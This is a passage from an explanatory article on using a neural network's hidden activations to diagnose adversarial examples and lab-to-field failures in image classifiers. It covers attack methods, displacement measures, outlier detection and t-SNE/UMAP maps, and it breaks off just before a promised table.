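# Inspecting a neural network's hidden representations to explain adversarial examples and lab-to-field failure

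## Hidden representations and the two kinds of failure

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training means repeatedly running the network on labelled examples and adjusting the weights so that its answers fit the labels better. An image classifier is a network that takes in an image and returns one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "tumour". Between the image and the answer, it computes several lists of numbers, called hidden representations, which researchers inspect to work out why the network gave the answer it did.

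Researchers have most reason to inspect a network's hidden representations when it fails despite excellent test scores. Sometimes a person alters an image too slightly for anyone to see, and the classifier's answer changes. In other cases, a classifier that did well on laboratory data does badly on unaltered photographs from real use.

### From pixels to a predicted class

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) experimented on a classifier small enough to trace from input to output. Its inputs are images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, which the network receives as 784 numbers between 0 and 1.

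The first layer consists of 100 units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies every pixel by a weight of its own, sums the products, adds a constant, and passes the total through a fixed S-shaped curve that squeezes it to a value between 0 and 1. That value is the neuron's activation. The 100 activations, written in order, form the layer's activation vector. A second layer of 100 neurons does the same with the first layer's activations as its input. The final layer produces ten numbers, one per digit, without the squeezing curve. These are the logits, the raw scores for the classes. A standard formula (softmax) turns them into probabilities that add up to one, and the predicted class is the digit with the largest logit. In symbols, with σ for the curve:

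h₁ = σ(W₁x + b₁), h₂ = σ(W₂h₁ + b₂), logits = W₃h₂ + b₃

An activation vector with 100 entries is a point in a 100-dimensional space, called the activation space of that layer. A direction in this space is a mixture of neurons with fixed weights, some of which may be negative. The dot product measures how far an activation vector points along a direction by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. A score computed this way is called a linear readout. Each class has its own row of weights in W₃, and that row is a direction, so each logit is a linear readout of the last hidden layer plus a constant.

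Suppose a layer has three neurons with activations (0.9, 0.1, 0.6), and the weights are (2, −1, 1) for "3" and (1, 3, 0.5) for "8". The logit for "3" is 1.8 − 0.1 + 0.6 = 2.3 and the logit for "8" is 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.5, so the network outputs "3". If the second activation rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the logits become 2.0 and 2.4, and the output changes to "8".

When Szegedy and colleagues collected the digits that most strongly activated one neuron, the digits had a stroke in common, such as a diagonal. Digits that scored highest along a randomly chosen direction resembled each other just as much. Researchers therefore often treat a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, as a direction. Unless two feature directions are at right angles, the readout of one feature is affected by the other. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*,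 Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) write the readout of a feature as its own strength plus the strength of every other active feature multiplied by the overlap of the two directions. With directions of length one and an overlap of 0.3, a second feature of strength 2 adds 0.6 to the readout of the first.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly, on purpose, so that the network errs although a person's answer would stay the same. Formally, let f be the classifier, x an input it classifies correctly and δ the change. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if

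- the size of the change is at most a small budget: ‖δ‖ ≤ ε;
- the prediction changes: f(x + δ) ≠ f(x);
- the true class of x + δ is still the true class of x.

The size ‖δ‖ is usually either the largest change to any one pixel or the Euclidean length of the whole change. Under the first measure, a limit of 2/255 lets each pixel change by at most two brightness steps in a common image file. No program can check the condition on the true class for a photograph. Stevinson and colleagues could check it in their synthetic data, where a simple sum determines the right answer, and they recomputed that sum after every change. For photographs, they followed the usual practice and kept the original label.

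By 2004, researchers had shown that spammers could get past linear spam filters, which are simpler than deep networks, by adding innocent words to a message. Szegedy and colleagues discovered adversarial examples in deep networks and introduced the term in a paper that appeared in December 2013, though later work usually dates it to 2014. In every network they studied, they managed to find an adversarial example for every image they tried. In one set of photographs, imperceptible changes led a well-known classifier to label every picture an ostrich.

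Their most useful measurement here is a comparison with random noise. A version of the small digit classifier, trained on half of the MNIST training images, made errors on 2% of the test images. Random noise with a typical size of 0.06 per pixel raised the error to 2.2%, while deliberate changes of about the same size (0.062) raised it to 100%. The method guaranteed the 100%, because the search continued until the classifier got each image wrong. The informative findings are how small the deliberate changes were and how little harm random changes of that size did.

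Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an arithmetical reason for the contrast. If a neuron has 784 inputs with weights of magnitude 0.1, and every pixel changes by 0.05 in the direction of its weight's sign, the contributions add up and the neuron's total shifts by 784 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 3.92. If each pixel instead moves up or down at random, most of the contributions cancel and the typical shift is about 0.14, smaller by a factor of 28 (the square root of 784). The aligned shift grows in proportion to the number of pixels, even though no single pixel changes more. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that this linear build-up is the main cause of adversarial examples. That claim is still disputed, but the arithmetic shows why an attacker has to search for the change and can't just add random noise.

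The standard search method is projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. It relies on the loss, a number that grows as the network's scores fit the correct label less well, and it has three steps:

1. Start at a random point within the budget ε of the original image.
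2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives for each pixel the direction that raises the loss, and move every pixel a small step α that way.
3. Project back into the budget: if a pixel has moved further than ε from its original value, return it to the nearest allowed value.

The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops rising, then often restarts from another random point. One round is x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇L)), where Π is the projection and α is the step size. The method is called "descent" because raising the loss means lowering its negative. Stevinson and colleagues, for example, used 50 rounds with a step size of ε/4 and five restarts.

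Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 starting points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers, so a few restarts usually work about as well as thousands. They acknowledge that following the gradient could miss isolated points with higher loss, so failing to find an adversarial example is good evidence of robustness but not proof.

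### Distribution shift and lab-to-field failure

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it is later used on. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets in which such shifts arise naturally. In one, the task is to detect tumour in small patches of lymph-node tissue. Accuracy averaged 93.2% on new patches from the hospitals that supplied the training data, but only 70.3% on patches from a hospital that had supplied none. Earlier work on similar slides suggests that hospitals differ mainly in how they stain the tissue.

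A shift does not always reduce performance. Koh and colleagues also examined real datasets, including driving footage from different places, where a shift caused no appreciable drop. Lab-to-field failure refers only to a large drop in performance between test data collected like the training data and data from real use.

Plant disease diagnosis is a well-documented case of lab-to-field failure. Much of the research uses PlantVillage, a collection of well-centred plant images on plain backgrounds, and *Rethinking Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2025) notes that networks trained on it often fail on the pictures that farmers send in. *AgriPath* (2026) cites one study with 98.99% accuracy on a part of PlantVillage and another in which accuracy fell to just above 31% on field images. Because these figures come from different studies, the difference between them doesn't measure the drop from lab to field.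 *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it keeps the network design fixed. On PlantDoc, a collection of photographs from natural settings, training on pooled data from several sources raised the disease F1 score, which penalises both missed and false diagnoses, from 12.88% to 39.64%, a large improvement but still a poor result.

Part of such a gap may arise because the new data are harder, rather than because of the shift. Koh and colleagues give the example of finding wheat heads in overhead photographs. Where wheat grows more densely, any network would do worse, even one trained on that region. To account for this, they hold the test images fixed and change only the training data. A network trained with some images from the target countries scored 63.3%, and one trained without them scored 49.6% on the same kind of image, so the shift accounts for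 those 13.7 points. The tumour figures lack this control. The 93.2% and the lower score come from different hospitals' patches, so the gap of 22.9 points could include some difference in difficulty.

Nobody searched for the failing input in any of these cases, which separates them from adversarial examples. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) formalizes this difference. For naturally occurring damage such as fog, blur or sensor noise, it averages the classifier's accuracy over the kinds of damage, ideally weighted by how often each occurs. For adversarial changes, it uses the accuracy under the worst change within the budget, tailored to that classifier, and this can be very low even when the average is high.

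An investigator can compare an adversarial example with the nearly identical original, which the network classifies correctly, so any difference between their activations must come from the small change. A field photograph has no such counterpart, and it differs from the laboratory images in lighting, background, camera and often the plant itself, all at once.

### Three candidate causes behind the same scores

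Research on both failures considers three possible causes. The first is that the network relies on the wrong features. These predicted the label in training, but either a tiny change to the input can reverse them or they no longer predict the label in use. A feature that fails in use is called a shortcut, and one example is the plain background behind a laboratory leaf. The second cause is interference between features. When a layer represents more features than it has dimensions (superposition), their directions overlap, and one feature causes a false reading in another. The third is noise, small random disturbances that grow through the layers until they outweigh the evidence for the right class. These causes can act together, and Stevinson and colleagues, who argue for interference, say that no single explanation covers every adversarial example.

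The output scores are not enough to distinguish these causes. In the three-neuron example, the answer flipped because one activation rose from 0.1 to 0.4. A misleading background, an overlapping feature, or accumulated noise could have caused that rise, and the logits would be 2.0 and 2.4 in each case. Different activations can also give identical logits. In the same example, (0.9, 0.1, 0.6) and (0.75, 0.1, 0.9) both give 2.3 and 1.5. The real digit classifier has 100 activations in its last hidden layer and only ten logits, so the activations can change in at least 90 independent directions without changing any logit.

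A network's confidence doesn't reliably reveal these errors either. When Goodfellow and colleagues altered images to fool a digit classifier, it misclassified 89.4% of them and assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared whole networks with matching outputs. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so it draws a single picture, and the complete behaviour of each hidden neuron can also be drawn as a picture. An open-ended evolutionary search produced one network that drew a skull, and the researchers trained another by the conventional method to draw exactly the same skull. The evolved network came close to handling different concepts in separate parts, whereas the trained one split single concepts into disconnected pieces and tangled them with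 others. The comparison shows that the same outputs can come from very different internal representations, but these are toy networks, and it is still a hypothesis that such disorder harms large ones.

Looking inside does not settle the matter by itself. *TinyCNN* (2026) reports that the collapse from PlantVillage to PlantDoc coincides with the network's attention drifting off the leaf and onto the background, as measured by a method that marks the image regions with most influence on a score. That fits the wrong-features account, yet the drift could accompany the failure without causing it. An investigation therefore takes the following questions in order:

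1. Which inputs, layers and measurements should the investigator compare?
2. Where do the failing inputs lie in activation space, relative to inputs that the network classifies correctly?
3. What do the neurons and directions that changed respond to?
4. Which cause fits the change best: wrong features, interference or noise?
5. Does the failure disappear when the investigator alters the suspected feature, activation or training data?
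6. How much does the evidence prove, and for which inputs?

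## Choosing the inputs, layers and measurements to compare

Before recording any activations, an investigator should check that the network itself made the error. Software may have prepared the image incorrectly, the label may be wrong, or the people using the system may have changed how they take pictures or act on the results.

Preprocessing is everything software does to an image before it reaches the first layer. In *Words as a window*, for example, Dharmaretnam, Foster and Fyshe (2021) rescaled photographs to 224 by 224 pixels for one classifier and 299 by 299 for another, then adjusted the pixel values by their mean. If the field software skips such a step, or swaps the red and blue channels, the network receives numbers unlike those in its training data. A quick test is to run some laboratory test images through the field software. If accuracy drops on these too, the preprocessing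 is at fault, because the images and the network have not changed.

A screening programme in Thailand shows that much of a failure can lie outside the network. The software examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. They found that clinics with limited resources could not always produce photographs that met the software's thresholds for image quality. *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review article in Retinal Physician, describes a prospective study at several Thai sites in which a deep learning system matched retina specialists, but its quality thresholds rejected between 8% and 39% of images. Poor lighting, limited connectivity and disrupted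 workflow also affected the screening.

Accuracy leaves out rejected photographs, so it can stay high while the service fails. Suppose the software rejects 20 of 100 photographs and reads 95% of the other 80 correctly. Its accuracy is 95%, but only 76 patients get a correct reading. Referral counts can mislead too. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study of 7,651 Thai patients, reports 94.7% accuracy for vision-threatening disease and 2,412 referrals, but the referrals include patients with ungradable images or poor eyesight as well as those with disease. Better lighting might prevent some of these referrals without changing the network.

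Labels need the same scrutiny. In the clinics' existing routine, a nurse assessed each photograph before sending it to an ophthalmologist, and Beede and colleagues found that some nurses were better at assessing photographs than others. An investigator who treated the nurses' grades as the right answers would blame the network for some of the nurses' mistakes. The study of 7,651 patients instead compared the software with a reference standard from trained retina specialists. If a second expert opinion on every image is too expensive, the investigator can at least have an expert relabel a sample of the failures without seeing the network's answer.

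### Comparison sets

If the failure survives these checks, the investigator needs inputs to compare it with. For an attack, the basic set has three members:

- the clean image x, which the network classifies correctly;
- the attacked image x + δ, which it misclassifies;
- the clean image with random noise, x + n, where the noise has the same norm as the attack: ‖n‖ = ‖δ‖.

Comparing the attacked image with the clean one rules out differences in content as the cause, but any disturbance of that size might change the activations just as much. Adding noise of the same size to the clean image tests this. If the attack moves the activations much further than the noise does, the direction of the change to the image matters as well as its size.

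Random noise used for comparison with an attack should match both its largest pixel change and its Euclidean length. Suppose an attack moves every pixel up or down by exactly 2/255. Noise spread evenly between −2/255 and 2/255 has the same maximum but only about 58% of the Euclidean length, so the attack could move the activations further merely because it is larger. Choosing +2/255 or −2/255 at random for each pixel matches both measures. Pixels can't go below black or above white, so the investigator should measure the norm again after cutting off impossible values. One draw of noise could be unrepresentative, and repeating the test with ten or twenty draws takes little extra computation.

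Random noise lacks an attack's spatial pattern, which may follow edges or textures. Adding the same perturbation δ to a different image controls for this pattern, because δ keeps its size and pattern but no longer fits the image it was made for.

A field photograph has no exact counterpart in the laboratory, so the investigator compares groups of laboratory and field images from the same class. Otherwise, a difference in the mix of classes can look like a difference in how the network represents them. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 1.0 on diseased leaves and 0.2 on healthy ones in both settings. If 20% of the laboratory images and 60% of the field images show disease, its overall average is 0.36 in the laboratory and 0.68 in the field, even though its average response to each kind of leaf is the same.

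It also helps to split the field images of each class into those the network gets right and those it gets wrong. A change in activations between laboratory and field that appears equally in both groups is unlikely to explain the errors by itself. Matching by class still leaves other differences between laboratory and field, so it can narrow down the possible causes but can't isolate one.

### Layers and pooling

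The choice of layer can determine what the comparison shows. Dharmaretnam and colleagues followed attacked images through Inception-v3, a widely used classifier of everyday photographs. They altered each of 100 images six times, each time towards a different wrong class, and discarded four failed attacks, leaving 596 attacked images.

To find out what a layer represented, researchers correlated its activations for an attacked image with its activations for 100 correctly classified images of other things, which gave a profile of 100 similarities. They computed the same kind of profile from word vectors, once for the true class and once for the attacker's target. Word vectors are lists of numbers that represent words by how people use them in text. The image's profile usually fitted the true class better in the early layers and the target better by the late layers. When the two classes were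 very close in meaning, the test stayed near chance through most of the network. Word use is an indirect standard for judging images, but the result suggests that someone who looked only at the last hidden layer would miss how far through the network information about the true class lasted.

No single layer is best for every case. *A Few Large Shifts*, a study of twelve combinations of dataset and network, measured where an attack's effect grew most from one layer to the next. For small images in ten classes, this was usually the step from the last hidden layer to the logits. For similar images in a hundred classes, it was a step between late hidden layers, and for one family of networks on larger photographs, it was usually the first step. The investigator should therefore record activations after every main block of the network. If one layer has to represent the rest, the investigator should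 choose it using some of the images and report results on the others, because a layer may stand out in the first set only by chance.

In an image classifier, each layer usually produces a grid of activations for every channel, where a channel is one pattern detector applied at every position. A layer with 512 channels and a 7 by 7 grid has 25,088 activations. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, note that the raw activations of modern networks easily exceed a million numbers, too many for distance-based methods to work well. Average pooling replaces each grid with its mean, which reduces the 25,088 activations in the example layer to 512.

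Pooling discards position, so pooled activations are usually the better choice for comparing laboratory and field photographs, which don't line up. If a leaf is on the left in one photograph and on the right in another, a position-by-position comparison registers a large difference that has nothing to do with disease. An attacked image lines up with its original, so the investigator can compare every position. Pooling could hide a small local effect in this case. If an activation rises by 4.9 at one of 49 positions and stays the same elsewhere, the pooled value rises by only 0.1, and equal and opposite changes at two positions cancel completely.

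### Relative displacement by layer

For images that form pairs, the simplest measurement is how far the activations move. Let h(x) be a layer's activation vector for the clean image and h(x′) its vector for the changed one. The relative displacement is

r = ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ / ‖h(x)‖

If h(x) = (3, 4) and h(x′) = (3.6, 4.8), the difference is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The clean vector h(x) has length 5, so the relative change is r = 1/5 = 0.2. Dividing by the clean length makes layers easier to compare, because some layers produce much larger numbers than others. The investigator should calculate r from the full activation vectors, not from their positions on a two-dimensional t-SNE or UMAP map.

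The table below uses invented numbers to show a possible result of the three-image comparison. The attack and the noise have the same norm at the input.

| Layer | Length of clean vector | Distance moved under attack | Relative displacement, attack | Distance moved under noise | Relative displacement, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 50 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| Block 1 | 40 | 1.2 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
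| Block 2 | 20 | 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Block 3 | 10 | 4.0 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Last hidden layer | 8 | 7.2 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

Both changes start at 2% of the image. The attack's relative displacement grows 45-fold by the last hidden layer, while the noise's doesn't grow. This would show that the network amplifies the attack in particular, and that most of the growth comes after block 1. It wouldn't show which feature changed, or whether the change at block 3 caused the error. Testing the cause takes an intervention such as patching, which copies activations from one run of the network into another.

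Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) made an early measurement of this kind in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*. They attacked 30 images and compared the relative displacement at each layer of Inception v3 with the displacement under Gaussian noise. They measured length by adding up absolute values, whereas the example above uses Euclidean length. The attack's displacement grew with depth, and at the top it was far larger than the noise's. They plotted the growth without listing values and didn't state in the main text how large the Gaussian noise was, so the result supports the general pattern better than any precise ratio.

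They also trained a denoiser, a network that cleans up an image before classification, to bring the pixels back towards the original. Against their stronger attacks, it cut the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. The remaining disturbance grew through the layers until it was almost as large as the one the attack had caused. When they trained a denoiser to bring the logits back towards their original values instead, accuracy rose to 69.2%, even though this denoiser left more pixel error than the attack had added. Pixel error was therefore a poor guide to whether the classifier would recover, and displacement near the output was a much better one.

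If an investigator selects only successful attacks, displacement will inevitably grow somewhat towards the output. *Deviations in Representations Induced by Adversarial Attacks* (2022) measured three attacks with two kinds of distance and found that displacement mostly increased with depth. It included only images whose predicted class had changed, and its final step recorded only the predicted class, so the distance at that step was necessarily the same for every image. The informative part of such a curve is how early it rises. The choice of distance also matters. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two vectors, so it is zero for the move from (3, 4) to (3.6, 4.8), even though the relative displacement is 0.2.

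More recent measurements suggest that the growth is often concentrated in a few steps. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (*A Few Large Shifts*, 2025) calculated the average squared change per activation at each layer and divided it by the value at the layer before. They set a limit for each step at the mean growth under random crops, mirror flips and random noise, plus three standard deviations. Across the twelve combinations, 87.51% of attacked images exceeded the limit at some step, compared with 3.57% of the harmlessly changed images. On average, the largest growth factor made up 70.17% of the sum of all the factors.

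These figures need two qualifications. First, Yun and colleagues didn't make the harmless changes the same size as the attacks. A mirror flip alters far more of the image than an attack does, and a change that starts large has less room to grow. Second, adding up growth factors overstates the contribution of the largest one. With factors of 2, 2, 2 and 14, the largest is 70% of the sum, although the other three together multiply the change by eight.

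The concentrated jumps may be consistent with the progressive growth that Liao and colleagues reported. If the jump comes at a different layer for each image, an average over 30 images will look like a smooth climb. Plotting individual images before averaging them would reveal any such jumps.

Displacement also depends on the scale of each neuron, which is arbitrary. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, stresses that hidden activations can change while the network computes the same function. Many networks use neurons that pass on positive totals unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying such a neuron's incoming weights and constant by ten, and dividing its outgoing weights by ten, makes its activation ten times larger but leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Suppose an attack moves a layer's activations from (3, 4) to (3, 5), a relative displacement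 of 0.2. After the first neuron is rescaled this way, the same attack moves them from (30, 4) to (30, 5), a relative displacement of only about 0.03.

This problem is serious when comparing different networks, but less so when comparing an attack with noise in the same network, because both measurements share the same scales. Activations remain useful in practice. In Armenta's tests of adversarial detection on one small classifier, the last hidden layer's activations outperformed his alternative with five of six detectors.

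Distances between groups of images can be even less dependable. Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, found that distances between the activations of different classes gave inconsistent results. By some measures, the classes were further apart in an untrained network than in a trained one. They preferred to record which products of weight and activation were large for each class. By that measure, the average separation between classes in Inception-v3 fell from 0.365 on ordinary photographs to 0.064 on stylised versions. Part of this fall could come from the change in classes, because the ordinary photographs covered all 1,000 classes and the stylised set shares only 200 of them.

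### Detecting unusual activations

Relative displacement works only for pairs of images. For a field photograph, the investigator can ask instead whether its activations are unusual compared with those of the training images. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts how far an activation vector lies from the average while allowing for how much the activations normally vary in that direction:

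D(x) = √[(h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ)]

μ is the average activation vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together. Suppose one neuron has a standard deviation of 10, another has a standard deviation of 1, and the two are unrelated. An input that differs from the average by 10 on the first neuron alone has a Mahalanobis distance of 1. An input that differs by 5 on the second alone has a distance of 5, so it counts as far more unusual even though its difference from the average is half as large. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change the distance, because the covariance adjusts to match.

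For a classifier, the usual method computes a separate average for each class and takes the distance to the nearest one. *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020) credits Lee and colleagues with applying the measure across layers in 2018, on the reasoning that an attack too small to detect in the pixels may be obvious in deeper layers. Pooling is nearly essential because the covariance matrix has about 131,000 distinct entries to estimate with 512 pooled activations, and about 315 million with all 25,088. Capelli and colleagues note that the version covering several layers uses another classifier to combine their scores, and that training it requires examples of attacked or unusual inputs, which the investigator may not have.

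An unusual activation vector doesn't prove that the network's answer is wrong. Yun and colleagues built a different detector from hidden activations and set its threshold so that it flagged about 5% of normal images. It flagged 78.78% of images with severe pixelation and 35% of images with strong random noise. When they reset the threshold using harmless images with the same kind of damage, the rates returned to about 5%. A detector calibrated in the laboratory may therefore flag most field photographs merely because they come from the field. Attackers who know how a detector works can also design images that fool both the classifier and the detector.

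*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines the opposite error, in which an image with something plainly wrong in it gets a normal score. The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes often failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit. Anthony and colleagues tested 40 methods for detecting images unlike the training data, on seven benchmarks and three network designs. They labelled the colour of objects such as ink marks in 11,355 images. In the main test, they trained classifiers to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones using images without ink or colour charts, then checked whether each method could detect images that contained them.

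Most methods were better at detecting images with a foreign object when its colour resembled that of the lesions. Performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen unusual image as more unusual than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing scores 50%. With the Mahalanobis method, AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. Methods that rely on hidden activations lost 7.1 percentage points on average when the colour was unlike the lesions, compared with 1.5 points for methods that rely mainly on the output or the last hidden layer. Classification accuracy was still about 9 points lower on images with black ink, and 20 points lower on images with purple ink.

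The gap in detection between black and red objects might arise because they appear in different kinds of photograph, not because of their colour. To rule this out, Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts while keeping their texture, and most methods still did worse on colours unlike the lesions. They also trained classifiers to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright on chest X-rays, and added small squares of varying brightness to the test images. Detection was on average 6.31% better for the brightest squares than for the darkest. When they darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new classifiers, dark squares became easier to detect than bright ones, by 4.28%. This reversal is good evidence that detection depends on how closely an object resembles the region the network uses.

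They explain this with the Mahalanobis formula, which discounts movement in directions where the activations already vary a lot among training images. Differences in the colour of the marks tended to lie along those directions (a rank correlation of 0.47). When they removed the five directions most sensitive to colour, the gap between similar and dissimilar ink narrowed for several methods. They found those five directions using colour charts and tested the correction on ink, so the correction can carry over from one kind of object to another.

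The reported scores may overstate how well all 40 methods perform, because they use the best settings for each method, including the choice of layer. Someone investigating an unexplained field failure can't choose settings this way, because they don't know what object to tune for. The two industrial benchmarks are also small, with only 16 and 18 images of ink marks. A normal Mahalanobis score is weak evidence that a field photograph contains nothing new, especially if the suspected object looks unlike what the network learned to respond to. Investigators can judge how much to trust a normal score much better by adding that object to some laboratory images and measuring how often the detector flags it.

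## Drawing two-dimensional maps of activations

Relative displacement and Mahalanobis distance summarise each image in a single number. To compare many images at once, investigators often draw a map in which each dot represents one image's activation vector. Failing images may form their own group, fall inside the wrong class, or lie between classes. A layer with 512 pooled activations has 512 dimensions, so any method of drawing it in two discards some information. The three common methods are principal component analysis, t-SNE and UMAP.

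### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the activations vary most and plots the images along them:

1. Subtract the average activation vector μ from every activation vector.
2. Compute the covariance matrix Σ, as for the Mahalanobis distance.
3. Find the eigenvectors of Σ, which are the directions that Σ stretches without turning. The one with the largest eigenvalue is the first principal component, v₁. The second, v₂, has the most variance of any direction at right angles to the first.
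4. Plot each image at the coordinates v₁·(h(x) − μ) and v₂·(h(x) − μ).

Each eigenvalue equals the variance along its component, so the share of the variance that the map shows is the sum of the two largest eigenvalues divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

PCA preserves the broad layout of the data along the two chosen directions and discards everything else, so two dots can coincide even when their activation vectors are far apart. The projection never lengthens a distance, so dots that are far apart on the map are at least as far apart in the layer itself. The same formula works for new images, so an investigator can fit the map to laboratory images and add field images later without moving the existing dots. PCA suits questions about large-scale differences, such as whether field images as a group have shifted away from laboratory images, or whether one image lies far from all the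 others.

### t-SNE

Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE) in 2008. It arranges the dots so that images with similar activations end up close together. Let hᵢ be the activation vector of image i and yᵢ the position of its dot. The algorithm first turns the distances from image i into probabilities, which are high for near neighbours and almost zero for distant images:

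p(j|i) = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(−‖hᵢ − hₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The width σᵢ determines how far the neighbourhood of image i reaches. The user sets it indirectly by choosing a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours. The algorithm then adjusts σᵢ until the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how widely they spread, equals the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity. An image that gives a probability of 1/30 to each of 30 others, for instance, has a perplexity of 30. σᵢ is smaller in crowded regions than in sparse ones, which evens out differences in density. The size of a cluster on the map is therefore a poor guide to how spread out the activations are.

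Next, the algorithm combines the two directions of each pair into pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, where n is the number of images. It computes a matching quantity from the positions of the dots:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

This formula falls off more slowly with distance than the exponential does. A plane has much less room around each point than a 512-dimensional space, and the slower fall lets moderately distant images sit further apart instead of crowding together. Finally, the algorithm moves the dots by gradient descent to minimise the mismatch between the two sets of numbers:

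KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ≠ⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

Because pᵢⱼ multiplies each term, separating two true neighbours on the map increases the loss far more than misrepresenting the distance between two images that were already far apart. t-SNE therefore preserves neighbourhoods but discards most information about density and about distances between groups. The axes have no meaning, and t-SNE provides no formula for adding a new image.

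### UMAP

Uniform manifold approximation and projection (UMAP) works much like t-SNE. Steinberg and Munro (2021) describe the main differences in *Visualizing Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Inputs*. UMAP shifts and scales the distances around each point before it turns them into affinities. It then combines a pair's two affinities, a and b, as a + b − ab, whereas t-SNE averages them. For example, UMAP combines affinities of 0.8 and 0.5 into 0.9. UMAP then minimises a cross-entropy, which also penalises unrelated images that land close together, and it saves time by applying that penalty to a random sample of pairs. The user sets the number of neighbours, commonly 15, instead of a perplexity.

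t-SNE and UMAP suit exploratory questions: which images have similar activations, and do they form groups that nobody has labelled? Researchers also use such layouts for activation atlases, which add a picture of what each region of the map responds to.

### Class separation by layer

In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2016) drew t-SNE maps of several small image classifiers, using 2,000 images per map. They measured class separation with the neighbourhood hit, the average share of a dot's six nearest dots that belong to its own class. For photographs of house numbers, the last hidden layer of a fully connected network scored 20.94% before training and 67% after. The first hidden layer scored 52.78% after training. A convolutional network, which was also more accurate (93.76% against 77.38%), scored 85.02% in its last hidden layer.

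Their results for handwritten digits show why such scores need a baseline. The last hidden layer of the trained network scored 98.36%, but the raw pixels scored 89.12% and the same layer before training scored 83.78%. Someone who saw only the trained network's map could easily credit training with clusters that were mostly present in the raw pixels.

On the house-number maps, each digit formed two clusters. Rauber and colleagues looked at the images behind the dots and found dark digits on light backgrounds in one cluster and light digits on dark backgrounds in the other. They then converted the images to outlines, which look the same in both cases, and trained the networks again. The double clusters disappeared, and accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points for the fully connected network and 0.65 for the convolutional one. The conversion also removed colour and fine detail, so the higher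 accuracy may not come entirely from removing the light–dark difference. Still, this is a good way to use a map, because the researchers used it to find a possible explanation and then tested that explanation by changing the images.

### Where clean and attacked images separate

Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2024), in *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*, mapped clean and attacked images together, layer by layer, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They counted a clean image and its attacked version as overlapping if the clean image's dot was closer to the attacked version's dot than to any clean dot of another class.

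In a conventional network with 28 convolutional layers, almost every pair overlapped in the early layers, but the overlap fell to nearly zero within the last of three groups of blocks. It fell one block earlier for attacks that limited the change to each pixel than for attacks that limited the Euclidean length of the whole change. In a second network, designed by an evolutionary search, the overlap under the per-pixel attack dropped at an early layer, returned to nearly 100%, then fell again.

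Valentim and colleagues calculated the overlap on the maps, so the early dip could be a real change in the activations or a poor map of that layer. Relative displacement at the same layer would help to decide between the two. The general pattern has better support from a study they cite, in which Cianfarani and colleagues compared clean and attacked representations without drawing maps and found high similarity in early layers and almost none at the end of undefended networks. The exact layers may differ in other networks, because Valentim and colleagues used only one trained copy of each design and couldn't reproduce the conventional network's results when they retrained it.

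Steinberg and Munro devised POP-N ("preserving output predictions" in N dimensions), a score for how well a map displays attacked images. For each attacked image, they find the nearest dot for a clean image and check whether that dot's class matches the network's prediction for the attacked image. The score is the share of attacked images that match. They tested it on the 512 activations in the last hidden layer of an 18-layer network, using three attacks on 9,276 CIFAR-10 images. The table gives average scores for two-dimensional maps over 100 random seeds.

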